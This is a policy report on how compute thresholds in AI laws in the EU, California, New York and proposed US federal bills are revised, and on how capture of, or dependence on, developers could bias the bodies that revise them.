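# Capture and dependence on developers in the expert bodies that revise AI thresholds

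## What AI thresholds are and who can revise them

Some laws on artificial intelligence place their heaviest duties only on companies whose models exceed a set threshold. The threshold is usually an amount of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Union sets it at 10^25 FLOP and California at 10^26. Depending on the law, a company whose model exceeds the threshold must assess the model's risks, publish a safety framework or report serious incidents, while a company whose model is just below it has few duties under the same provisions. This report uses "developers" for the companies to which a threshold applies or could apply.

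Legislators have seldom treated a threshold as final, because AI changes faster than statutes do. Several have given an agency or an expert panel the power to change the threshold, or the job of advising on when to change it. Developers hold much of the information these bodies need, such as how much computation a model took and what it can do. A body that relies on developers for people, data, access or money may come to share their view of where the threshold should be. Political scientists use the term "capture" for cases where a special interest, through its own efforts, consistently steers public decisions away from the public interest and towards its own. How exposed AI thresholds are to capture depends first on who may change them, in which direction, and who can block the change.

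### How a compute threshold works

Article 51 of the European Union's *AI Act* classifies a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can perform many different tasks, as having "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model has these capabilities once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. Its developer then takes on extra duties, including risk assessment, incident reporting and cybersecurity. The developer may try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model, exceptionally, carries no such risk. California law defines any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations as a "frontier model", with no presumption for the developer to rebut.

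Compute stands in for capability because larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models. It also has practical advantages over a direct measure of capability. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, part of the 2025 law known as SB 53, lists three of them as aims for any future definition: developers should be able to tell before training whether the law will cover them, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the answer. Compute does well on the first two, because a developer has to plan and pay for a training run before starting it. It does only fairly well on the third, because outsiders can estimate a run's compute from the number of chips and the weeks they ran, but the exact figure is in the developer's own logs. Capability tests do worse, at least on timing, since nobody can run them until the model exists.

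A fixed compute threshold goes out of date as training methods improve. For most language models, a common rule of thumb puts training compute at six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments in the training data). A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is just above the European threshold and about an eighth of California's. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given level of ability every year, then three years later a developer could build an equally able model with 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both thresholds. To keep covering models of that ability, the European threshold would have to drop by a factor of nearly seven.

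Cheaper chips and larger budgets are an argument for raising the threshold instead. As more companies can afford 10^25 FLOP, the threshold covers models well behind the most advanced, and a legislature that meant to regulate a handful of leading developers ends up regulating dozens. Whether the threshold should fall or rise therefore depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to catch a fixed level of danger should fall as methods improve, while one meant to identify the leading developers should rise as the most advanced models use more compute.

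The statutes differ on what thresholds should track. Under SB 53, the definition of a frontier model should track models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which is a relative standard. Article 51 of the EU AI Act calls for thresholds that "reflect the state of the art" and lists algorithmic improvements and hardware efficiency as examples of what might justify a change. A developer who wants a higher threshold and a safety researcher who wants a lower one could both cite that provision in good faith. This matters for capture because a revising body with an ambiguous goal can raise or lower the threshold a long way and still claim to be following its instructions.

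Whoever writes the counting rules can also change which models the law covers without changing the threshold itself. Developers often continue training a model after the first long run, by fine-tuning it on narrower data or by reinforcement learning, in which the model improves through feedback on its attempts. If the operations used in this later training count towards the total, more models cross the threshold.

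### The European Union: one body decides, another advises

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has the power to change the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, which lets it change non-essential parts of an EU law when that law authorizes it to. The Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts the act and sends it to the European Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit. Either of them can block the act by objecting within three months, a period they can extend by another three, but neither can rewrite it.

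Article 51 says that the Commission "shall" adopt such acts, but only "when necessary", and it sets no schedule or outside trigger. The 10^25 threshold remains in force if the Commission decides that no change is necessary or never considers the question, so delay is enough for a developer content with the current number.

The advisory body is the Scientific Panel of Independent Experts. According to the European Commission, it has 60 members, who serve in a personal capacity for renewable terms of 24 months. Most work in academia, and the rest work in public-sector bodies, independent research or civil society. The Commission recruited for several areas of expertise, including compute measurement, and announced the full membership on 1 June 2026. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair. Members must have no conflicts of interest with model providers and must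 publish a declaration of interests. Industry is formally represented in a separate Advisory Forum, alongside academics and civil society groups.

According to Artificialintelligenceact.eu's guide *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel advises on which models count as carrying systemic risk and helps develop methods for testing them. It can also send a "qualified alert" about a particular model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. An alert needs a simple majority and must set out the relevant facts and the reasons for concern. It can lead the Commission to designate the model as carrying systemic risk, using criteria such as the number of parameters, dataset size and number of registered users.

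Designation can bring in a model that used less than 10^25 FLOP, as a case-by-case alternative to moving the threshold. The panel has the most leverage over designation, since an alert doesn't oblige anyone to change the threshold. Designation is appealing when methods improve unevenly and one unusually efficient model falls below the threshold, but it scales badly if dozens do.

The panel depends on the Commission for information. A panel member acting as rapporteur, with the backing of at least a third of the panel, may ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer, but the AI Office may refuse. An expert who suspects that the threshold is out of date must therefore persuade 19 colleagues and then the AI Office before seeing the developer's figures. Even then, the Commission decides what the threshold should be. Anyone hoping to influence the European threshold would do better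 to focus on the Commission's staff than on the panel, although a panel opinion in favour of a change would make it harder for the Commission to defend inaction.

### California: from a board with a veto to a yearly recommendation

California's legislature designed a much stronger body for revising thresholds in 2024, but did without one in 2025. The earlier design is in the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047. Both houses passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing in part that focusing on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

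SB 1047 applied to a "covered model", one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. It also applied to anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. California's Government Operations Agency was to update both compute figures by regulation each year from 1 January 2027. It had to consider how much computation had gone into models already identified as reasonably likely to cause critical harm, similar thresholds in federal rules, and input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government. Critical harm meant, roughly, mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from causes such as cyberattacks on infrastructure.

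No regulation could take effect until the Board of Frontier Models approved it. The board was to have nine members:

- The Governor would appoint five, subject to confirmation by the state Senate: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and experts in AI safety, in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- The Speaker of the Assembly would appoint two academics with expertise in AI.
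- The Senate Rules Committee would appoint two members, for whom the bill laid down no field of expertise.

All nine members had to be free of outside influence, could not take instructions from anyone and could not hold an incompatible job. None could have a financial interest in an entity the board regulated, when appointed or during their term. Members could serve for at most eight consecutive years.

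The industry seat is an odd fit with the ban on financial interests. A salary or shares from a developer above the threshold would presumably disqualify a candidate, so the seat would have gone to someone from a smaller company, or to a former employee of a large developer who had sold their shares. Neither would be neutral about thresholds. The founder of a company training models at 8 × 10^25 operations owns no part of a regulated firm but still has a large stake in whether the threshold stays at 10^26. The ban covered only interests in developers that were already regulated, even though a threshold decision determines which developers will be regulated next. It also had no look-back period, so a candidate could have left a regulated developer shortly before appointment.

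The safeguards against politicians were weaker than those against companies. Members could serve for up to eight years, but whoever had appointed them could remove them at any time. A governor unhappy with a vote could have replaced any of the five members, out of nine, whom the governor appointed, though the Senate would have had to confirm each successor.

The board could have approved or rejected the agency's number but not written its own. If the agency had adopted no regulation before January 2027, the original 10^26 figure would have stayed in force until it did, so a board that refused approval would have preserved the existing threshold. Neither the agency nor the board could have changed the $100 million cost test, which rose only with inflation. If the price of cloud computing had halved, a 10^26 training run would have cost $50 million and fallen outside the law, and lowering the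 compute figure would not have brought it back in. The effective threshold would have risen to about 2 × 10^26 without anyone deciding to raise it.

SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, has no such board. By 1 January 2027 and each year afterwards, the Department of Technology must assess recent evidence and recommend whether to update three definitions: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The last adds a revenue test to the compute test. The department sends its report to the legislature, which need not act on it. SB 1047 specified that its board would be independent of this department.

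An advantage of leaving the decision with elected legislators is that a bill to change the number needs hearings and votes, which happen in public. But this process is slower, and a developer that fails to persuade the department can try again with the legislature. The department must also seek input from industry, among others, and must align with any federal definition so far as that is consistent with the purposes of the state law. If Congress gave a federal official power over a similar threshold, that official's decisions would therefore also affect California's recommendations.

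### New York

New York's frontier-AI law is the RAISE Act, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups with California's law and a more recent one in Illinois. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that New York and California both use revenue only to define a "large frontier developer". Revenue therefore determines who bears the heavier duties, and anyone revising the law's reach has to consider a revenue threshold as well as a technical one.

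The RAISE Act set up an office for large developers within the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator. Such oversight does not by itself include power over the definitions. An agency with general rulemaking authority can usually fill gaps in a statute, for instance by explaining how to count the computation used for fine-tuning, but it cannot replace a number that the legislature enacted. It needs express authority to do that, which California's legislature included in SB 1047 but left out of SB 53.

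### The federal proposals of 2026

None of the three federal bills under consideration in early December 2026 had become law. The most detailed power to revise thresholds is in the first version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. It defines a frontier model by the familiar figure of 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Some duties apply only to large developers, those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. Others apply only to very large developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the same period.

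A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise any of these figures by regulation but could not lower them. The sponsors' summary, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026), calls this rulemaking authority "narrow". The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years, decide whether an increase was warranted, and publish the decision and the reasons for it. Any increase would go through public notice and comment and take effect no sooner than 180 days after final publication.

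The criteria are hard to reconcile with the one-way power. Each threshold is meant to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest, taking account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. But as algorithms improve, smaller training runs produce models that present the same risk. If the computation needed halves every year, as assumed earlier, a model that took 10^26 operations in the first year would take about 1.3 × 10^25 three years later. The Under Secretary would have no power to cover such models, even if convinced that they were dangerous.

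A reasonable argument for the restriction is that companies below the threshold could plan without worrying that an official would extend the law to them, and only Congress could impose duties on anyone new. But an official who can only loosen a rule is an unusually attractive target for lobbying. Developers just above the threshold might gain by lobbying the Under Secretary, and at worst the threshold would stay where it was. People who wanted a lower threshold would have no reason to approach the Under Secretary except to argue against an increase. Lobbying seems a larger worry than an official extending the law to more companies, at least while training methods are improving quickly.

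The July text also has no special independence rules for the Under Secretary, who would hold this power and be subject only to the general ethics law for federal officials. Its conflict-of-interest and funding-transparency requirements apply to independent verification organizations, the private bodies that would assess the largest developers, and a separate ban on financial ties covers compliance auditors. Its expert panels would advise on licensing the verification organizations and would have no role in setting thresholds. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique published on the forum LessWrong, adds that the Commerce Secretary alone would choose the Under Secretary, whereas the President nominates and the Senate confirms every other under secretary in the department. The critique also finds no funding or special hiring authority for the new office, both of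 which were in an earlier draft of the legislation.

By December Trahan had put forward a revised FRONTIER Act without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor, and there were two rival proposals. The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, was still a discussion draft. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three and found that under each, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would run a system for evaluating advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. None of the three would override stronger state laws, so California's threshold and a federal one could coexist.

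MONITOR would require approval before a developer released an advanced model and, like FRONTIER, relies on independent verification organizations for testing. SAFE AI would place government evaluators inside the companies. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the department's AI testing body, require developers to keep the growth of their models' capabilities within set bounds. Hashim and colleagues concentrate on testing, licensing and liability, and do not discuss who could change the threshold that determines which models these systems cover. When the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs announced the SAFE AI outline in November, it promised that the law would be "built to adapt as the technology changes" but did not say who would adapt it. Who can change the threshold matters less under these two bills than under the FRONTIER Act, since a regulator that sets safety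 standards or licenses individual models has other ways to tighten or relax the rules. It still matters, because a developer below the threshold never comes before the regulator.

The table sets out the powers over thresholds in the enacted laws and in the two bills with a defined revising body.

| Body | Power over the threshold | Membership | Final decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Amends the 10^25 FLOP figure by delegated act; can designate individual models | The EU's executive | The Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects |
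| EU Scientific Panel | Advises on classification and sends alerts about individual models | 60 independent experts on renewable two-year terms | The Commission |
| Board of Frontier Models, California (SB 1047, vetoed) | Would have approved or rejected yearly regulations | Nine appointees, one from the AI industry | The Government Operations Agency and the board together |
| Department of Technology, California (SB 53) | Recommends changes each year, first by 1 January 2027 | A state department | The legislature |
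| RAISE Act office, New York | Oversees large developers; would need an express grant to change definitions | Part of the Department of Financial Services | The legislature, absent such a grant |
| Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security (FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text) | Could raise thresholds but not lower them | One official chosen by the Commerce Secretary | The Under Secretary for increases; Congress for reductions |

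## What capture means and how to tell it from influence or error

A decision that developers liked is not enough to show capture. Developers will lobby any body that can move a threshold. Some of their arguments will be right, and some thresholds will end up where developers wanted them for good reasons. The FRONTIER Act proposed an official who could raise thresholds but never lower them. Such an official is an easy target for lobbying, but that alone doesn't show capture either.

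### Stigler's argument

The modern theory of capture dates to 1971, when the economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. A favourable rule can bring large gains to a few companies while costing everyone else only a little. Stigler estimated that American quotas on imported oil cost at least $5 billion a year, or about $25 per person. That was too little for most people to object, while the oil companies had billions at stake. According to ProMarket (2021), Stigler took from the economist Mancur Olson the idea that a compact group organizes more easily than a large, scattered one.

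One of Stigler's tests concerns a numerical threshold, the maximum weight of a truck. By the early 1930s every American state limited truck weights, and railroads were losing short-haul freight to trucks. Stigler expected stricter limits where trucks competed most directly with railroads, and looser ones where many farmers owned trucks or where good roads could bear the load. The limits for four-wheel trucks fitted this prediction, with the three factors accounting for about half of the variation among the 48 states. Texas and Louisiana even set a lower limit specifically for trucks that competed with the railroad. A truck serving two or more railroad stations could carry 7,000 pounds, while a truck serving only one could carry 14,000.

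The two-station rule is strong evidence, because road damage doesn't depend on how many railroad stations a truck visits. The pattern across states is weaker evidence, because legislators who cared only about their roads would also have allowed heavier trucks where the roads were better. Stigler inferred the purpose of a law from who gained by it, and later scholars attacked that step in particular. Every rule benefits someone, so finding a beneficiary doesn't show what the rule was meant to do.

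### A stricter test

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, proposed a higher standard of proof. Under it, the influence has to be deliberate as well as consistent, and anyone who alleges capture has to show three things:

1. a standard of the public interest, specific enough that evidence or argument could prove it wrong;
2. a shift in policy away from that standard and towards the special interest;
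3. deliberate action by the special interest, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Much of the famous evidence for capture fails this test. In an 1892 letter, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, then a young federal regulator, because the commission would come to share the railroads' views. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss point out that it proves only that one interested observer expected capture, because it contains no evidence of what the commission later did.

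For AI thresholds, the public-interest standard is probably the hardest of the three to supply. Writing in ProMarket, Carpenter suggested taking it from the statute, so that capture means bending policy away from what the legislature enacted. That would work fairly well for the FRONTIER Act, whose thresholds are meant to cover only models that present catastrophic risk, so a critic could show that a new threshold missed dangerous models. It works less well for Article 51 of the EU AI Act, which can be used to justify either raising or lowering the threshold, so even an honest panel could face accusations it can't refute. Special interests can also capture legislatures. If developers had persuaded legislators to adopt a lax statement of purpose, a panel that followed it faithfully would not count as captured.

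Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when a special interest reduces the benefits of regulation but the public is still better off than with no regulation. It is strong when the public would do better to scrap the rules or replace them entirely. Suppose the right threshold is 10^25 FLOP and developers get it set at 3 × 10^25. The law still covers the largest models, so this is weak capture and a reason to repair the panel rather than abolish it. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish Stigler's kind of capture, in which established companies use regulation to keep rivals out, from "corrosive capture", in which companies weaken rules that cost them money. With AI thresholds, corrosive capture would usually mean a number that is too high, while capture aimed at rivals would mean one low enough to cover them.

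Carpenter and Moss admit that requiring proof of intent may lead them to miss real cases. Developers' internal emails, which might show intent, seldom become public. One alternative is to presume capture whenever a body keeps adopting what the companies it regulates propose, and let the body rebut the presumption. This would be much easier to apply, but it would penalize a panel for accepting correct arguments, and a good AI panel will often agree with developers, who hold much of the evidence. Requiring proof of intent seems right for accusations of capture. Safeguards require less proof, since nobody has to show that a panel is captured before barring its members from owning shares in developers.

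### Capture without a bribe

In Stigler's picture, officials trade favours for votes, money or later jobs. Two newer accounts need no such trade.

*Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner 2010) starts from the fact that American agencies must consider everything people submit during rulemaking, with no limit on how much they submit. A company with a large legal and technical staff can therefore send in comments, studies, follow-up memos and petitions at very little risk to itself. Public interest groups with small budgets fall behind on the reading and find it harder to explain the dispute to their donors, and some drop out. The agency then hears mostly from one side, which is also the side likely to sue, and even officials who resist will probably concede some points. In Wagner's account, the winner can wear opponents down without ever having to persuade them.

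Wagner calls this information capture, which means using excessive information, and the burden of handling it, to gain control over a rule. Secrecy can have a similar effect because it makes information harder for everyone else to get. For AI thresholds, what developers leave out may matter more than how much they send, because a panel can hire people to help it read 4,000 pages but can't review training logs it doesn't have.

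Wagner adds that information capture can happen when nobody is trying to manipulate anything, which conflicts with Carpenter and Moss's requirement of intent. For example, five developers might each file 800 honest pages on how to count the computation used in fine-tuning, and two civil society groups with one engineer between them might give up halfway. The decision would then favour the developers, though none of them planned it. This isn't capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition, but it is still a fault in the process. The remedies, such as page limits or a paid expert for the civil society groups, are the same as if the developers had done it on purpose, so intent matters much less for deciding whether to fix the process than for assigning blame.

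In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, Kwak (2014) tries to explain why American bank regulators so often sided with the banks before the crash of 2007–2009, when many of them seem to have sincerely believed that free financial markets were good for the public. Kwak argues that regulators are more easily persuaded by people they see as belonging to their own group, by people of higher status, and by people they know socially. Laboratory and field experiments support each of these claims in a general way. In a Swiss military training programme, for instance, officers trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, even though the platoons had been assigned at random. Kwak also describes a visit to a large financial institution in 2010 by staff setting up a new consumer protection agency. An employee of the bank's regulator said "No, I'm one of you" to an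 executive who had mistaken the employee for one of the visitors and introduced himself.

On an AI panel, for example, a member who studied with a developer's researchers, admires their work and meets them at conferences may trust their estimate of a model's dangers over an outsider's equally good one. But cultural influence doesn't always favour industry. Kwak contrasts bank regulators with staff at the Environmental Protection Agency, many of whom took the job because they wanted to protect the environment. A panel recruited mainly from AI safety organizations might lean towards a low threshold for a similar reason.

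Kwak concedes that cultural capture isn't always capture in the strict sense, and that it is usually impossible to prove it decided an outcome, because people have several reasons for their beliefs. The bank regulators, for example, had read Nobel-winning economists who favoured free markets. Carpenter and Moss apply their usual test here too, counting a change in the intellectual climate as capture only if it harms the public and the companies deliberately set out to bring it about.

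### Lobbying, error, agreement and dependence

Lobbying is an attempt to influence a decision. A developer that spends $10 million arguing for a higher threshold and loses has not captured the expert body. If it wins, whether that is capture still depends on whether the new threshold serves the law's purpose worse than the old one.

Honest error is harder to separate from capture, because both produce bad thresholds. Repeated mistakes in developers' favour are weak evidence of capture. If each mistake were as likely to favour developers as not, the chance of five in a row favouring them would be about 3%. But with yearly reviews, five decisions take five years, and the mistakes may share an innocent cause. For example, a panel that underestimates how fast training methods improve will set the threshold too high every year, even without pressure from developers. Stronger evidence would be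 that the panel kept making the same mistake after someone had pointed it out, and that developers had worked to prevent the correction from being considered.

A panel that agrees with developers on the merits looks captured to outsiders because it chooses the threshold the developers wanted. A captured panel would choose it for different reasons. If people with no stake in the outcome can check the evidence and reach the same threshold, the developers' support doesn't count against that threshold.

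Expertise dependence is a panel's need for people, data, access or money from developers. It differs from capture, which is something a special interest does to a panel. A panel that gets all its compute figures from developers can still set the right threshold if the figures are accurate and the panel interprets them sensibly. But dependence makes capture easier. It also makes capture harder to detect, because the people best placed to notice a misleading figure work for the company that supplied it.

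### Four invented cases

Suppose a law is meant to cover models that could cause catastrophic harm and no others. Its threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and an expert panel decides where the threshold should be.

**Developers show that the threshold catches harmless models.** They ask the panel to raise it to 10^26 FLOP and publish test results for all 40 existing models between the current threshold and the proposed one. Outside laboratories repeat the tests and find no dangerous capability in any of the models, so the panel agrees. This isn't capture, even though developers lobbied for the change and will save money from it, because the law now fits its purpose better. The panel may still be wrong. The tests could have missed something, or better training methods could make a model of 5 × 10^25 FLOP dangerous next year. Those are reasons to review the threshold again soon.

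**The panel makes the same decision on data that only developers hold.** Nobody outside the companies can repeat the tests. The panel sees the same 40 results and might publish an identical opinion, so an observer cannot tell whether this is capture. Suppose the developers had tested 60 models and left out 20, eight of which showed dangerous capabilities. The true rate would be 8 in 60 instead of 0 in 40, and if the omission was deliberate, that would establish capture. If there were no other models, the decision was as sound as in the first case but harder to check. The panel would do better to seek access than to debate the developers' honesty. If it could test 15 models drawn at random from the full list of 60, it would have about a 92% chance of including at least one of the eight.

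**A large developer supports a threshold that burdens smaller rivals.** It backs a cut to 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which would bring in six smaller companies. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 0.025% of revenue for a company earning $20 billion and 10% for one earning $50 million. Stigler would have suspected self-interest, which is a plausible motive. But Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports a caution from Sam Peltzman, who extended Stigler's theory, that rules on drug testing and bank safety may benefit the public on balance and still fall hardest on small firms, because large ones absorb fixed costs more easily. If the six companies' models are dangerous, the cut serves the law's purpose whatever the large developer hoped to gain. It is capture through a stricter rule if the models are harmless and the large developer's campaign is what persuaded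 the panel. Small companies can sometimes do well in such fights. Under the oil quotas that Stigler studied, the smallest refineries received quotas worth 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%.

**A panel funded by safety-minded donors lowers the threshold.** Carpenter and Moss wrote mostly about industry, but they note that unions or activists can also capture regulation, as when activists value safety more highly than the public does. The donors should therefore face the same test as the developers. Their money alone doesn't prove capture, and neither does the lower threshold, which might be correct. The case for capture would be stronger if the donors had picked members for their known views, or made next year's grant depend on a lower threshold, and the panel had then dismissed good evidence that the newly covered models were harmless. A government that pressed the panel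 to spare a national champion would deserve the same scrutiny, even though it could say it was acting in the national interest.

The threshold rises in the first two cases and falls in the others, but the direction of the change doesn't determine whether a case is capture, influence or error. Even an unchanged threshold can serve a special interest.

### Early evidence from AI policy

Research on capture in AI is young and consists mostly of work on how companies try to influence policy. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with current and former congressional staff, academics, think-tank experts and grantmakers, mostly in the United States. They contacted nobody who then worked for a company developing general-purpose models. They showed interviewees a list of ways an industry can influence policy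 and asked which were most relevant to AI.

| Channel of influence | What it involves | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through funding, computing power and jobs | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding information or selecting what to release | 9 |
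| Cultural capture through status | Officials' deference to technical or social standing | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing press coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Money, or favours such as speaking invitations | 4 |
| Information overload | Sending officials more than they can assess | 1 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delaying or disrupting the work of a body | 1 |

Most interviewees did not think that American AI policy was captured, though many worried about how much influence industry had. The majority feared rules that were too weak, or no rules at all. An expert at a European think tank said that companies had tried to raise the compute thresholds in the EU AI Act so that fewer models would count as advanced. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to move an argument onto technical details, where officials can't match them. An argument over how to count FLOP would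 suit that tactic well. No interviewee suggested that officials identified with the AI industry in the way Kwak described in banking.

Each count is the number of interviews in which a channel came up as important. It doesn't measure how strongly the channel works, so advocacy might change more decisions than agenda-setting despite its lower count. The single mention of information overload is weak evidence that Wagner's problem won't arise, because in early 2024 no American agency was enforcing rules written for general-purpose AI, and there were few rulemakings to overload. Only three interviewees discussed the use of regulation against competitors. One of them doubted that it was a current aim because AI companies had yet to make money from their products. That reason is weaker now that a bill in Congress has a category for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue.

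Wei and colleagues also asked what AI regulation should achieve and got 14 goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but the other goals ranged from innovation to community empowerment. Experts who disagree about the goal will disagree about whether a policy has moved away from it, so the first part of Carpenter and Moss's test is likely to be hard to apply.

In a larger study two years later, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and bribery to "hyping technologies" and "playing victim", and looked for them in 100 news articles. Researchers had shared 25 of these in a private discussion forum. The other 75 were Reuters reports from the months around three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU AI Act. The team found 249 instances, with at least one in every article except 11 of the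 Reuters reports. The most common groups were attempts to shape public debate and "elusion of law", such as ignoring copyright or privacy rules or interpreting them in a self-serving way. The most frequent justification was that regulation stifles innovation.

This work is useful as a catalogue, and it includes conduct by governments, such as repeating industry's framing while playing down other views, that an account centred on lobbyists would miss. It has serious problems as a measure of how much capture there is. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum articles but only 3% of the Reuters reports, so the totals depend heavily on where the articles came from. Two people first labelled each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, at least one in common for another 44, and none in common for 35. They then settled their differences by discussion, which removes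 simple mistakes but doesn't show that a different team would have chosen the same labels.

The larger problem is that a company can do most of the things on the list without changing any policy. A chief executive who complains in public about unfair rules adds one to the count even if every legislator ignores the complaint. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, the 249 instances are mainly evidence that companies acted. They provide little evidence of whether policy moved away from the public interest, or why. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish effects on regulation, but still conclude that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency, which goes well beyond what a count of news reports can support. Foundations, including MacArthur and Luminate, fund the lab where three of the seven researchers work. As with the donors in the fourth case, this funding is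 a reason to check the labelling but not to dismiss it.

### Is "capture" only a name for decisions people dislike?

A sceptic could argue that defining capture carefully is wasted effort because people use the word for any decision they oppose, and there is plenty of support for that view. Brookings' *What is regulatory capture?*, a review of Carpenter and Moss's book, describes capture as a "rather undisciplined political idea". After the financial crisis, commentators on the left and the right both blamed captured regulators. In AI, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* uses the idea to argue for stronger regulation, while *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses it to argue against a central government regulator. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some companies whose accusations of capture serve their own interests.

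Carpenter and Moss think that people diagnose capture far too often, and their test is a response to that habit. Someone who says that a panel raised a threshold because developers captured it has to name the standard the panel departed from, and the claim fails if the models it no longer covers turn out to be harmless. Someone who merely dislikes the decision usually can't name such a standard. It helps if critics name it before the panel decides, because almost anyone can find a principle afterwards that the decision violates.

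The sceptic is right that the test will not settle some disputes. Two people who disagree about how much risk the public should bear may agree on every fact about a threshold and still disagree about whether it was a betrayal. And when the evidence is in developers' files, a true accusation may remain unproven for years. Critics who lack proof can still point out who pays the panel and who supplies its data, and ask for safeguards, without claiming that anyone is captured.

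## Dependence on developers for staff, data and money, and ways to reduce it

To decide whether a threshold is set correctly, a revising body needs people who understand current models, data on how developers train and test them, access to the models, and money. Developers employ most of these people, hold most of the data, control access to the models, and could easily fund the work.

Some remedies end the body's reliance on developers, while others shift it to another party, such as a government department or a donor. One way to tell them apart is to ask who could still stop the body's work by refusing to cooperate. Relying on a department is usually better than relying on a developer, because the department doesn't bear the costs of being above the threshold. But it doesn't fully solve the problem, because governments also want AI companies to invest in their countries.

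### People who understand current models

Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Office has had the power to demand documents from developers, run its own evaluations and request access to the most advanced models. Companies that don't comply face fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

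Recent outside assessments suggest how much the EU unit's 36 people could do. From August to October 2026, METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), answering this one question took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks. Apollo Research, another evaluator, announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it is putting six people inside OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, for four months. If the EU unit did nothing but projects the size of Apollo's, it could finish 18 a year. It also has rules to enforce, so the real number would be much lower.

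Von Knebel argues in *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, that hiring more people is difficult because private companies pay more. If an agency can offer an engineer $200,000 a year and a developer offers $1 million, an engineer who spends two years at the agency gives up $1.6 million. Some people will accept that because they care about the work, and others because they have already made their money at a developer and may still own its shares. The pay gap therefore affects the views of the people an agency hires as well as their number.

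Government testing bodies have recruited from developers since their early days. Geoffrey Irving came to the UK AI Security Institute from Google DeepMind, after earlier work at OpenAI. Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, became head of AI safety at the American institute now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These two senior appointments show that governments look to developers for expertise, but they don't establish what share of either body's staff came from developers.

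The argument for such hiring is that it lets an agency check figures it would otherwise have to take on trust. Suppose a developer reports that a model took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and outsiders know that the company ran 20,000 chips for 90 days, each with a maximum speed of 10^15 operations a second. Someone who has managed training runs might expect the chips to reach about 40% of that speed, which gives roughly 6 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the reported figure. The difference may have an innocent explanation, such as time lost to breakdowns or chips assigned to other work, but the agency now knows to ask the developer about it.

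This knowledge goes out of date quickly. An engineer who left a developer in 2024 may know little about how it trains models now, so an agency that relies on former employees has to keep hiring new ones. Von Knebel warns that temporary arrangements can increase dependence if the agency doesn't retain what it learns from them. The risk is greatest with secondments, in which a company lends staff to a government department. The developer remains their employer and can recall them, perhaps halfway through a threshold review. Staff who expect to return to industry might also go easy on it, but that is a separate question about incentives.

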